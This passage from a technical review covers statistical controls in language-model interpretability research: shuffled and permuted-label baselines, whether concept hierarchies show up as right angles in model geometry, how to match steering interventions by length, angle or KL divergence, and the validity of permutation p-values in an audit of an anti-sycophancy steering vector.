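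Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal add that this does not show the features are interpretable, because a learned dictionary that nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive. For example, the point (3, 1) in two dimensions has coefficient 3 on the first axis and 1 on the second. Swapping the coefficients gives (1, 3), which is 2.83 units from the original point, almost the original's whole length of 3.16. The swap ruins the reconstruction even though the axes have no meaning. Training fits an SAE's coefficients and directions to each other, so mismatching them would damage the reconstruction whatever the features stood for.

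The permutation also changes the angles between directions that are active together, which changes the length of the reconstruction. Giglemiani and colleagues found that preserving some of those angles made their synthetic activations much closer to real ones, so part of the damage here may come from changing the angles.

### Learning a direction from the wrong labels

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, wrote 636 short sentences and scored each from −5 (despair and self-blame) to +5 (compassion and peace). A linear regression then predicted the scores from a model's representations of the sentences. Its accuracy measure, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. The regression's weights, scaled to length one, give a direction $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ that should carry the score.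 Zhao removed that direction from every representation,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}})\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

and ran the regression again on what was left. For the control, the direction came from a regression on permuted scores, but the second regression still had to predict the real ones. The table gives $R^2$ averaged over 20 divisions of the sentences into training and test sets.

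| Representation | Nothing removed | Real direction removed | Permuted-label direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BGE-large | 0.791 | 0.499 | 0.789 |
| MPNet | 0.743 | 0.400 | 0.740 |
| MiniLM | 0.634 | 0.262 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.758 | 0.439 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 0.781 | 0.273 | 0.776 |

Removing the permuted-label direction never changed $R^2$ by more than 0.005, while removing the real one lowered it by 0.29 to 0.51. This rules out the possibility that deleting any one fitted direction would cause the drop. The model also represents the score outside the real direction, since the second regression still recovered a good part of it.

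Removing the real directions took out between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in the representations, while removing the permuted-label directions took out substantially less. Random directions held even less. A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction that holds as much variance as the real one. I expect that removing the real direction would still have the larger effect, but the published control does not establish this.

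More seriously, permuting the scores breaks their link with everything about the sentences, including word choice. A baseline that used only the words and word pairs in each sentence, with no language model, reached an $R^2$ of 0.444. This is well below the models' results, but it shows that the scores correlate considerably with vocabulary. Zhao also notes that sentences at the upper end may use more contemplative phrasing. A direction that encoded this phrasing but not states of mind could pass the permuted-label control.

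The same objection applies to the accompanying permutation test. It reran the original regression on 200 sets of permuted scores, none of which did as well as the real scores in any of the five representations. The p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, is good evidence that the representations and the scores are related, but it doesn't show what relates them.

### When the result survives the shuffle

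In the previous two experiments the shuffled level lost the effect. In a dispute about how language models represent categories, it kept it.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the output end of Gemma-2B, an older model than the one Richards used. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's unembedding vector. They predict that hierarchies of meaning appear as right angles. Pushing the model towards "animal" should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

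They tested this on 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They first whitened the unembedding vectors, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. Then they estimated a vector for each category from its words and measured the cosine between each parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference. The cosines were close to zero, as predicted.

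Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that random data gives similar results. They attributed this to the whitening, which makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. Categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" produced the same patterns, and so did an untrained model's random unembeddings. The longer version of the paper includes a toy vocabulary of six letters with perpendicular vectors, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a alone is a "lant". If the letters have unit vectors $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, the blegg vector is $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})/3$ and the lant vector is $\mathbf{a}$. The lant vector minus the blegg vector is $(2\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{c})/3$. Its dot product with the blegg vector is $(2-1-1)/9 = 0$, so the prediction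 holds exactly even though the hierarchy is meaningless.

After an early version of this criticism, Park and colleagues added a shuffled baseline. They shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words but left the category lists unchanged, and the cosines stayed near zero.

The reason is set inclusion: every word on the "mammal" list is also on the "animal" list. After the shuffle, "dog" may carry the vector for "sandwich", but it carries that vector in both lists. Park and colleagues derive the consequence for plain averages, which are close to the estimates they used. Suppose the parent list has $n_w$ words and the child list has $n_z$ of them. Shuffled, whitened vectors behave roughly like independent random draws in $d$ dimensions, so two different ones have a dot product near zero and each has a squared length near $d$. Only the $n_z$ shared words then contribute to the product of the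 two averages:

$$\mathbf{v}_z\cdot\mathbf{v}_w \approx \frac{n_z\,d}{n_z\,n_w} = \frac{d}{n_w}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}_w \approx \frac{n_w\,d}{n_w^2} = \frac{d}{n_w}$$

Subtracting gives $(\mathbf{v}_z - \mathbf{v}_w)\cdot\mathbf{v}_w \approx 0$. High dimension alone would not produce this, because if the child and parent vectors were unrelated and equally long, their difference would have a cosine of about −0.71 with the parent. For the same reason, another of the paper's baselines, which used a randomly chosen category as the parent, gave cosines far from zero. That baseline shows that the measurement isn't always zero, but it doesn't test the hierarchy.

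To address the set-inclusion problem, Park and colleagues estimated each category from a random 70% of its words, drawn separately for each category, so that many words used for "mammal" were missing from the estimate for "animal". The cosines from the real vectors stayed near zero, while those from the shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2, roughly nine standard deviations below zero for random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. They take this as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning after all.

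The split separates real vectors from shuffled ones, but it detects something narrower than hierarchy. Averaging over fewer random vectors gives a longer average, so $\mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}_w$ rises to $d/(0.7\,n_w)$, while $\mathbf{v}_z\cdot\mathbf{v}_w$ stays at $d/n_w$ on average. For a child list half the size of its parent, this gives a cosine of −0.24, close to the observed value. The real vectors avoid this negative cosine if the words in a category share some component that doesn't depend on which words are drawn.

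That shared component might not be the category's meaning. The word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" all appear under "mammal" and probably have similar vectors. When the split drops "dog" from one list, "dogs" can still supply a similar vector. In the extreme case where four forms of each word have identical vectors and the categories have no other structure, the same calculation gives −0.09 instead of −0.24. The shuffle scatters these forms, so it removes the effect of grouping them together along with the effect of meaning. Because single words are not exchangeable here, a better control would move all the forms of a word together.

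The same shuffle gives clearer evidence on another measurement, the similarity between sibling categories. The real vectors for categories such as "mammal" and "bird" point in similar directions, while the shuffled ones are almost perpendicular. Set inclusion can't produce this similarity, because neither category's word list contains the other's. Having "dogs" stand in for "dog" wouldn't make the "mammal" and "bird" vectors similar either.

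## How can the levels be compared at equal strength?

Sign-flipped vectors are usually shorter than real ones, so if both go into the model at their natural lengths, the real vector is the stronger intervention and may have a larger effect for that reason alone. Similarly, random planes capture less of an activation than active-feature planes do. Richards compares this to asking whether apples are sweeter than oranges when the apples happen to be large, the oranges small, and sweetness varies with size. Comparing fruit of the same size would solve the problem, but in activation space "size" can mean several things, and equalising one of them usually leaves the others unequal.

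### Equal length

The simplest method is to rescale every control vector to the length of the real one. Raj gives all the steering vectors at a layer the same length, $m$, which is their average length over the seven behaviours. A coefficient $\alpha$ then means the same thing for every behaviour at that layer. It doesn't mean the same thing at another layer or in another model, because the activations themselves differ in typical length. Raj therefore also reports the push as a fraction of the average length $r$ of an unsteered activation:

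$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,m}{r}$$

An $\eta$ of 0.2 means that the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

Matching by length needs no extra runs of the model and no choice of reference text, but the length of a push is a poor guide to its effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, much of the steering effect consisted of favouring a particular answer letter. The paper projected the steering vector onto the few directions that most affect the choice of letter. This projection was only 39% as long as the whole vector (15.4% of its squared length), yet it produced 96.3% of the effect by itself.

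Vectors of equal length can also turn activations through different angles. Adding a vector of length $a$ perpendicular to an activation of length $r$ turns the activation through an angle whose tangent is $a/r$ and stretches it to $\sqrt{r^2 + a^2}$. The same vector length therefore turns a short activation further than a long one. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that activation lengths vary considerably at most layers of a Gemma model, and less in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models.

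They compared steering methods at equal angle instead. A good argument for this is that, across seven models, classifiers given only an activation's direction identified concepts such as toxicity about as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than guessing. But length still affected the quality of the text. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations until their cosine with the concept direction was 0.7, the longest of four lengths, 20% above the original, always gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Modest increases in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the steering effect. So two pushes matched on angle can still differ in how much they damage the model.

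### Equal disturbance of the output

An experimenter can instead equalise how much each push changes the model's predictions on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ before the push and $q_i$ its probability afterwards,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise. If a push changes a model's split between two tokens from 50:50 to 71:29, the KL is 0.097.

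This is close to the level that Luo and colleagues chose. For each direction, they searched for the coefficient $c$ that brought the average KL, $\kappa$, to between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens on a set of neutral prompts. The search used only those prompts and no behaviour scores, so the experimenters could not tune a direction's strength to make its result look better.

For small pushes there is a simple formula for $\kappa$. The KL is zero when $c = 0$ and can never be negative, so $c = 0$ is a minimum and the first-order term vanishes. The leading term is quadratic:

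$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,\mathbf{v}^\top F\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction and $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive it for a push at an intermediate layer and the prediction of the next token:

$$F = J^\top H J$$

The Jacobian $J$ converts a small push at that layer into the resulting push on the final activation. $H$ is the covariance of the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. In other words, the KL is about half the variance of the changes that the push makes to the tokens' scores, with each token weighted by its probability. If every score rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities don't change. In the 50:50 example, the push moves the two scores apart by 0.895,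 so the variance is $(0.895/2)^2 = 0.200$. Half of that is 0.100, close to the exact KL of 0.097.

Now let $s$ be the behaviour score. To first order the push changes it by $c\,\mathbf{v}^\top\nabla s$, where the gradient $\nabla s$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the KL formula for $c$ and substituting gives

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{\mathbf{v}^\top\nabla s}{\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top F\,\mathbf{v}}}$$

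Once $\kappa$ is fixed, $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ is the same for every direction. The remaining fraction measures how much the score moves per unit of disturbance. Luo and colleagues argue that a test of specificity should isolate this quantity.

### A hundredfold difference at equal length

Consider two invented directions, A and B, each of length one. The model's predictions are much more sensitive to A.

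| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathbf{v}^\top F\,\mathbf{v}$ | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| $\mathbf{v}^\top\nabla s$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| KL at length 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Score change at length 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Length needed for a KL of 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Score change at a KL of 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

At equal length, push A produces a hundred times the KL of push B. Because KL grows with the square of the length, B has to be ten times as long as A to produce the same KL. A has the larger effect at equal length, but B has the larger effect at equal KL. If A were the real direction and B a control, the choice of matching would therefore determine whether the real direction had the larger effect.

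Differences this large occur in real models. Wang and colleagues computed $F$ exactly at four layers of GPT-2 Small. Between the most and least sensitive directions, the KL at equal length differs by a factor of roughly 50 to 95 million, depending on the layer. That compares two extremes, and an experimenter would hardly ever draw either at random. A more useful comparison is between the most sensitive direction and an average random one. The published figures imply that in a typical context at layer 3, the most sensitive direction disturbs the next-token prediction over 100 times as much as the average random direction does. At layer 9 the factor is at least 20. (These figures are for one context at a time. The sensitive directions vary between contexts, so averaging over many prompts would probably shrink the gap.)

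If a real direction happens to lie where the model is sensitive, random directions of equal length are too easy to beat. Raj's results include matching by length and by KL, so we can check how much this matters. At each of 109 steering settings, Raj compared the real vector with the 97.5th percentile of 20 random ones. The real vector exceeded that percentile at 105 settings when the random vectors had equal length, and at 92 when they had equal KL. The random averages were near zero both times, so the spread was probably wider under equal KL, since many random vectors presumably had to be longer to reach the same KL.

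### What equal KL costs

The main danger is pushing a weak direction too far. Suppose A's push is a fifth as long as the activation, and B's push has to be twice as long as the activation to match A's strength. If both pushes are perpendicular to the activation, A turns it by 11 degrees, while B turns it by 63 degrees and more than doubles its length. Ordinary text may never produce an activation like that. Any effect B then has could come from the model's response to a strange input, in which case it would have little bearing on B as a control.

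A push of that size may also be too large for the formulas to be accurate. Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the quadratic formula is guaranteed to be accurate. In small synthetic models, their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times that radius. The guarantee is conservative, so the formula can hold well beyond it. Luo and colleagues checked the formula in 12 fits and found that KL grew roughly with the square of the coefficient. But the change in score per unit of $\sqrt{\kappa}$ was not constant, although the second formula implies that it should be. A direction that does better than another at a KL of 0.1 might therefore do worse at 0.4. Luo and colleagues describe matched KL as fixing "an operating point rather than a dose".

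The result also depends on the reference prompts. In one sweep, Luo and colleagues recorded a KL below one ten-millionth on neutral prompts but a large effect on another of their measures. Averaging can also hide differences. A push that produces a KL of 0.1 on each of ten prompts has the same average as one that produces 1.0 on a single prompt and 0 on the other nine. "Equal KL" can also mean different things in different experiments. Raj measured KL only for the next token, on 48 prompts from the six behaviours other than the target.

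The search sometimes finds no match. Raj accepted a random direction if its KL came within 10% of the real vector's. This succeeded in 94.7% of attempts across all four models, but in only 82.0% of attempts in Mistral. The matched controls in Mistral therefore include only random directions that could reach the target KL, and these may not be typical of random directions in general.

Wang and colleagues instead steer with each method until a verb form such as "runs" reaches a set probability relative to "run", then compare how much each method has disturbed the other tokens. This suits comparisons between steering methods that all work. It would be awkward for comparing real and random directions, since many random directions would probably never bring the verb form to the set probability.

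### Equal projection into a plane

A geometric experiment like the one on Gemma needs a different kind of matching, because it has no steering push to equalise. The relevant size is the in-plane magnitude, which is the length of the projection $P\mathbf{h}$ of an activation $\mathbf{h}$ onto the plane. The experimenter can give the projection any target length $m$ by stretching or shrinking it and leaving the rest of the activation alone:

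$$\mathbf{h}' = (\mathbf{h} - P\mathbf{h}) + m\,\frac{P\mathbf{h}}{\|P\mathbf{h}\|}$$

The experimenter then measures around $\mathbf{h}'$. Every plane now has the same in-plane magnitude, but $\mathbf{h}'$ is a constructed activation that possibly no text would produce.

How far it lies from a real activation depends on the plane. Take an activation of length 100 in a space the size of Gemma's, and a target of 30. A plane built from two active features might start with a projection of 35, so the point moves by 5. A typical random plane starts with a projection of about 2.9, so the point moves by 27. The procedure removes one difference between the levels and introduces another, namely how far each measurement is from anything the model normally computes. (The numbers differ in Richards's experiment, but the difficulty is the same.)

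Equalising magnitude may not always be appropriate, because a large projection comes partly from choosing features that are strong in the activation. If meaningful planes have more of some property because the activation's projection onto them is larger, equalising the magnitude removes that part of the effect. The comparison then shows whether the choice of directions matters apart from magnitude. People who suspect that magnitude explains everything usually want to know this, but it is a narrower question than whether the levels differ.

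### Common support

An experimenter can avoid constructing new points by comparing only planes that already have similar magnitudes. This requires common support, a range of magnitudes in which every level being compared has observations.

Suppose an experimenter finds these in-plane magnitudes:

| Level | Smallest | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 20 | 60 |
| Shuffled | 15 | 50 |
| Random | 1 | 6 |

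The strengths of real and shuffled planes overlap between 20 and 50, so the experimenter can compare them there. The result applies only to that range, not to real planes above 50. The strengths of the random planes overlap with neither of the other levels. A single random plane at 35 would make the ranges overlap, but it would not solve the problem because the whole comparison would depend on that plane.

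Regression can't reliably fill the gap, because curves that fit the random planes' scores equally well can differ widely at magnitudes where there are no random planes. For example, if the random planes score 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 at magnitudes 2, 4 and 6, a straight line passes within 0.04 of all three points and predicts a score of 5.9 at magnitude 30. A curve that rises with the logarithm of magnitude fits just as closely but predicts 2.7. Real planes average 4.0 at that magnitude, so the choice of curve determines whether the random planes are predicted to score higher or lower than the real ones, and the data don't favour either curve.

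This is extrapolation, though the regression output may not show it. The software will report an estimate with a confidence interval, but the interval is valid only if the chosen curve has the right shape. Adding more random planes with magnitudes in the same range, 1 to 6, would narrow the interval without making the shape any more certain. Fitting all three levels together with a shared slope doesn't help either, because it assumes that random planes respond to magnitude as the others do, which is part of what the experimenter is trying to find out.

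Stretching the random planes' projections from 4 to 30 would allow measurements at 30, which would remove the need to extrapolate with the regression. But the experiment would then rely on points far outside the range that random planes naturally reach.

The result for the random level is then "no comparison", not "no difference", because finding no difference requires observations from both levels at the same magnitude. Richards included "undefined" among the possible verdicts in advance, and had to use it for the ordering of all three levels because the random planes' magnitudes were too low. The two kinds of feature plane could still be compared. The same problem can occur with KL. In an early sweep of 2,196 measurements, Luo and colleagues found no KL level that they could use for all their directions.

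## How much of the real direction survives shuffling?

After the failed sweep, Luo and colleagues fixed the KL at about 0.1 and compared one steering vector with three kinds of control. They had built the vector with CAA to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, and they added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The model chose between two answers on each of 128 test items. The score was the difference between the two answers' logits (the raw numbers a model converts into probabilities), and the real vector raised it by 4.232 on average.

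Luo and colleagues used 320 directions from each control family. For the shuffled control, the sign-randomised family, they gave each contrast pair an independent random sign. They decided in advance that the real vector had to beat every family at the 0.01 level.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effect | Directions that matched or beat the real vector | p-value | After Holm's correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
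| Isotropic | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |
| Top eight principal components | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |

The real vector passed the comparisons with the isotropic and principal-component directions but failed the one with the sign-randomised directions. Its effect was 80% larger than the 95th percentile of the isotropic family, but only 3% larger than the 95th percentile of the sign-randomised family.

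### Recomputing the p-values

Suppose the labels carry no information and the signs are exchangeable. The real vector is then equally likely to take any rank among itself and its $m$ controls. The chance that $b$ or fewer of the controls match or beat it is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Many researchers use $b/m$ instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives an example from genetics in which an experimenter tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if no gene has any real effect. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because a p-value of zero stays zero when multiplied.

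Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive across several tests. With three tests, the experimenter sorts the p-values in ascending order and multiplies them by 3, 2 and 1. If a corrected value is smaller than the one before it, the experimenter raises it to match. Here the raw values are 1/321, 1/321 and 5/321. Multiplying gives 0.0093, 0.0062 and 0.0156, and the middle value rises to 0.0093.

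The real vector failed narrowly. Four of the 320 sign-randomised directions (1.25%) were above it, and it would have passed with two (3/321 is 0.0093) but not with three. With so few draws, the true share of such directions could plausibly be from 0.3% to 3.2%. At the more common 0.05 level, the vector would have passed against all three families.

Luo and colleagues first planned 100 draws per family, which could not have produced a pass because the smallest possible corrected p-value was 0.030, above the 0.01 threshold. A pass needs at least 300 draws. The correction is arguably unnecessary, because the claim already requires the vector to pass every test. Without it, 100 draws could produce a pass, since the smallest possible p-value would be 1/101, but the result would depend heavily on chance. If 1.25% of sign-randomised directions beat the real vector, a sample of 100 will contain none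 of them 28% of the time.

Luo and colleagues also set a requirement for the items on which the vector did worst. They compared the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, which was −1.5 for the real vector, with the same figure for each control. The real vector failed against all three families. The published p-value implies that 310 of the 320 isotropic directions did at least as well on this measure. The vector raised the average score a lot but pushed some items the wrong way. Luo and colleagues did not establish how often a good vector would pass this requirement, so they treat the result as a failure to show specificity, not as evidence against it.

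### Where the sign-randomised directions point

The four sign-randomised directions that beat the real vector closely resembled it, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80. Across all 320 draws, the cosines with the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.577, about 41 times that for isotropic directions. A quarter of the cosines were above 0.5, and nearly one in twenty was above 0.9. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage.

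These are almost exactly the figures that random directions would give in three dimensions, where a cosine is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Its standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.577$, a quarter of cosines exceed 0.5, and one in twenty exceeds 0.9. In Qwen3-14B's 5,120-dimensional activation space, a random direction would essentially never have a cosine as high as 0.5 with the real vector.

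To see where the alignment comes from, write $\mathbf{d}_i$ for the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ for the average difference, and $\mathbf{u}$ for the unit vector along $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$. Before rescaling, a sign-randomised vector is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\mathbf{d}_i$, where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1. Its component along $\mathbf{u}$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u})$$

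The signs are independent and average zero, so this component has mean zero and standard deviation $\mathrm{rms}_i(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u})/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. By the same reasoning, the whole vector has a typical length of $\mathrm{rms}_i(\|\mathbf{d}_i\|)/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine is the component divided by the length, and the factors of $\sqrt{n}$ cancel:

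$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u})}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\|\mathbf{d}_i\|)}$$

$A$ measures how much of a typical pair difference lies along the real vector. For the vector in the table, $A$ is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577.

### Why more pairs do not help

Suppose each pair difference is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The first has length 3 and is the same for every pair. The second has length 4 and its direction is unrelated from pair to pair. Each difference then has length 5. Averaging 100 differences with the true labels keeps the shared part at 3 and shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.4, so the real vector lies almost entirely along the shared part.

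With random signs, a typical draw might have 55 pluses and 45 minuses, which leaves a tenth of the shared part, or 0.3. The unrelated parts again come to about 0.4, so the vector has length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 with the shared direction. With 10,000 pairs, a typical draw has 5,050 pluses and 4,950 minuses. The shared part falls to 0.03 and the unrelated parts to 0.04, so the cosine is still 0.6. Adding pairs shrinks both parts by the same factor, and rescaling the vector to full strength undoes the shrinkage.

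A more consistent signal makes the problem worse. In the extreme case, all the pair differences are the same vector $\mathbf{d}$, and a sign-randomised vector is $\mathbf{d}$ multiplied by the average of the signs. Unless the signs cancel exactly, rescaling it gives either the real vector or its exact opposite. Half of the usable controls therefore tie with the real vector, so the p-value is about 0.5 and the vector fails the test however strongly it affects the model.

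Rescaling removes the difference in length between the real vector and the sign-randomised ones. With 100 identical pairs, the sign-randomised vectors are typically a tenth as long as the real one before rescaling, so a test that compared lengths would easily tell them apart. But that test would only show that the pair differences agree with each other, not that the direction changes the model's answers.

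Leakage was common in Luo and colleagues' other stored data. They computed $A$ for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer and simulated 4,000 sign-randomised vectors for each. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and $A$ predicted this standard deviation with an average error of 0.075. All 21 combinations come from two related series of Qwen models, so other models may leak less.

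Luo and colleagues did the cosine analysis after seeing the main result. They rebuilt every control exactly from the saved random seed and left the preregistered verdict unchanged. $A$ was their second formula. The first matched the Qwen3-14B result by coincidence but did badly on the 21 combinations.

### Valid p-values and weak tests

Leakage reduces the test's ability to detect a real difference, but the p-value of 0.0156 remains valid because its validity depends on exchangeability, not on the cosines. A pass against leaky controls is therefore still good evidence, but a failure is hard to interpret.

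Throwing out controls for being too similar to the real vector makes the p-value invalid. Dropping every direction with a cosine above 0.8, for example, would remove all four that beat the real vector, and it would pass. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) show in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the formula is guaranteed to work when the set of shuffles forms a group, meaning that it includes the original labelling, the combination of any two of its shuffles, and the shuffle that undoes each one. The set of all sign flips meets these conditions, but a set chosen for its low cosines does not, since it excludes the original labelling.

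Exchangeability is also doubtful here. Luo and colleagues report that in their construction data the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Every pair difference therefore probably contains a "No"/"Yes" component, which would be in the real vector whether or not the model represents sycophancy. Because all the pairs share this component, it would also increase the leakage.

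### Balancing the signs

An experimenter can remove the shared part by using equal numbers of pluses and minuses. In the example with parts of length 3 and 4, the shared part then cancels exactly and only the unrelated parts remain. In general, balancing replaces each $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the formula by its deviation from the average:

$$A_{\text{bal}} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}_i(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u})}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\|\mathbf{d}_i-\bar{\mathbf{d}}\|)}$$

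Balancing helps much less if the pairs vary a lot along the real direction. Suppose half of them extend 9 units along $\mathbf{u}$ and the other half extend 3 units in the opposite direction, with the same unrelated part of length 4. The average along $\mathbf{u}$ is still 3, but $A$ is 0.86 and balancing only lowers it to 0.83.

Yang, Hannig and colleagues (2021), in *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations*, had already found the same problem in tests for differences between two groups, such as two types of cancer. They simulated two groups in 100 dimensions, shuffled the group labels, and found the direction between the means of the shuffled groups. In the shuffle that separated the means most, this direction was 56 degrees from the real one when the groups were close together, 33 degrees when they were further apart and 8 degrees when they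 were very far apart. They measured the evidence by how many standard deviations the real result lay above the average shuffled one. As the true difference grew, this measure rose and then fell, but it kept rising when they used only balanced shuffles.

Balanced shuffles don't form a group, however, so their p-values can be too small. Suppose there are two pairs whose differences are single numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the score is their sum. A quarter of the time, both differences are +1 and the real score is 2. The only balanced sign patterns are plus-minus and minus-plus, and both give a score of 0. With 999 balanced draws, a quarter of such experiments would therefore have a p-value of 0.001 even though there is no effect. With unrestricted signs, about a quarter of the draws would tie with the real score, and the p-value would be about 0.25.

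The distortion is much smaller with more data. Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Monte Carlo testing* that balanced shuffles of two equal groups give a false-positive rate of at most about twice the nominal level, plus a term that they expect to shrink in proportion to $1/n$. If that term is $2/n$, a test of 200 people at the 0.01 level could have a false-positive rate of up to 0.03. Their proof is for exchanging group labels, so the exact limit may not apply to flipping signs within pairs, but it is still a reason for caution about very small p-values from balanced controls.

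### Steering vectors that passed

After the main audit, Luo and colleagues ran a preregistered study to check whether any vector could pass the test, since a failure means little if none can. The study used 512 test items and 999 draws per family. This time the signs were balanced, with eight pluses and eight minuses in every block of 16 pairs. They tested one vector that switched the model from English to French, which they expected to be an easy case, and another for detoxifying text as a harder comparison.

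| Model | Vector | Average effect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | passed |
| Qwen3-14B | detoxification | 1.12 | did not pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | passed |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | detoxification | 2.65 | passed |

The vectors that passed also met the requirement for the worst items, so a vector can meet all the criteria at once. However, they were tested against controls with balanced signs, whereas the anti-sycophancy vector had failed against controls with independent signs. The study doesn't show that any vector could have passed the original version of the test, and Luo and colleagues did not report the cosines for the balanced controls.

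All three passes also disappear in a sensitivity analysis that allows small departures from exchangeability, which Luo and colleagues label $\Gamma = 1.10$. They do not define $\Gamma$. In the usual notation it limits the odds of one labelling against the other, so 1.10 would allow each sign a 52.4% chance of being positive. Over 500 pairs, that bias produces an average surplus of 24 pluses, slightly more than one standard deviation of the surplus that fair signs would produce. Even the French vector in Qwen no longer passes, despite its very large effect, which suggests that the analysis is severe.

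### How much alignment a direction needs

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of every control, so they could compare effect with cosine at equal KL. Their published bins cover 846 of the 960 controls.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Directions | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
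| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |

The effect depends on direction. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.898, so the vector does more than disturb the model. But directions at right angles to it still had 29% of its effect on average. The effects were also asymmetric, since directions with a cosine of 0.49 to the real vector raised the score by 3.60, while those at −0.49 lowered it by only 0.70. Pushes of this strength therefore seem to add to this particular score whichever way they point.

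The effect also rises quickly and then levels off as the cosine increases. A straight line from 1.23 at a cosine of zero to 4.23 at a cosine of one would give 2.13 at 0.30, but the observed average was 3.07. Some of the excess may come from pooling different families, because a principal-component direction with a cosine of 0.30 may contain other things that affect the score. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern, though, in a separate test using directions built to have chosen cosines to the gradient of the score. Raising the cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, increased the effect only 2.5 times.

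This flatness makes it hard to show that the real vector is special, because many directions that only partly align with it work almost as well. Sign-randomisation produces many such directions.

None of the three control families tests whether a higher score means less sycophancy. Luo and colleagues checked this with vectors for Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They asked each model about 64 facts twice, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right, and used two scoring methods. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the vector raised the score for correcting the mistaken user. In three of them, it also made the model do worse when the user was right, as one would expect if the vector had only made the model more likely to disagree.

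### Raj's near-zero averages

Raj's shuffled vectors had almost no effect on average, while the real vectors had an effect of 0.124. This appears to contradict the Qwen3-14B result, where shuffled directions came close to the real one. Both experiments use the same sign-flipping procedure. Raj says it destroys semantic alignment but does not report the cosines.

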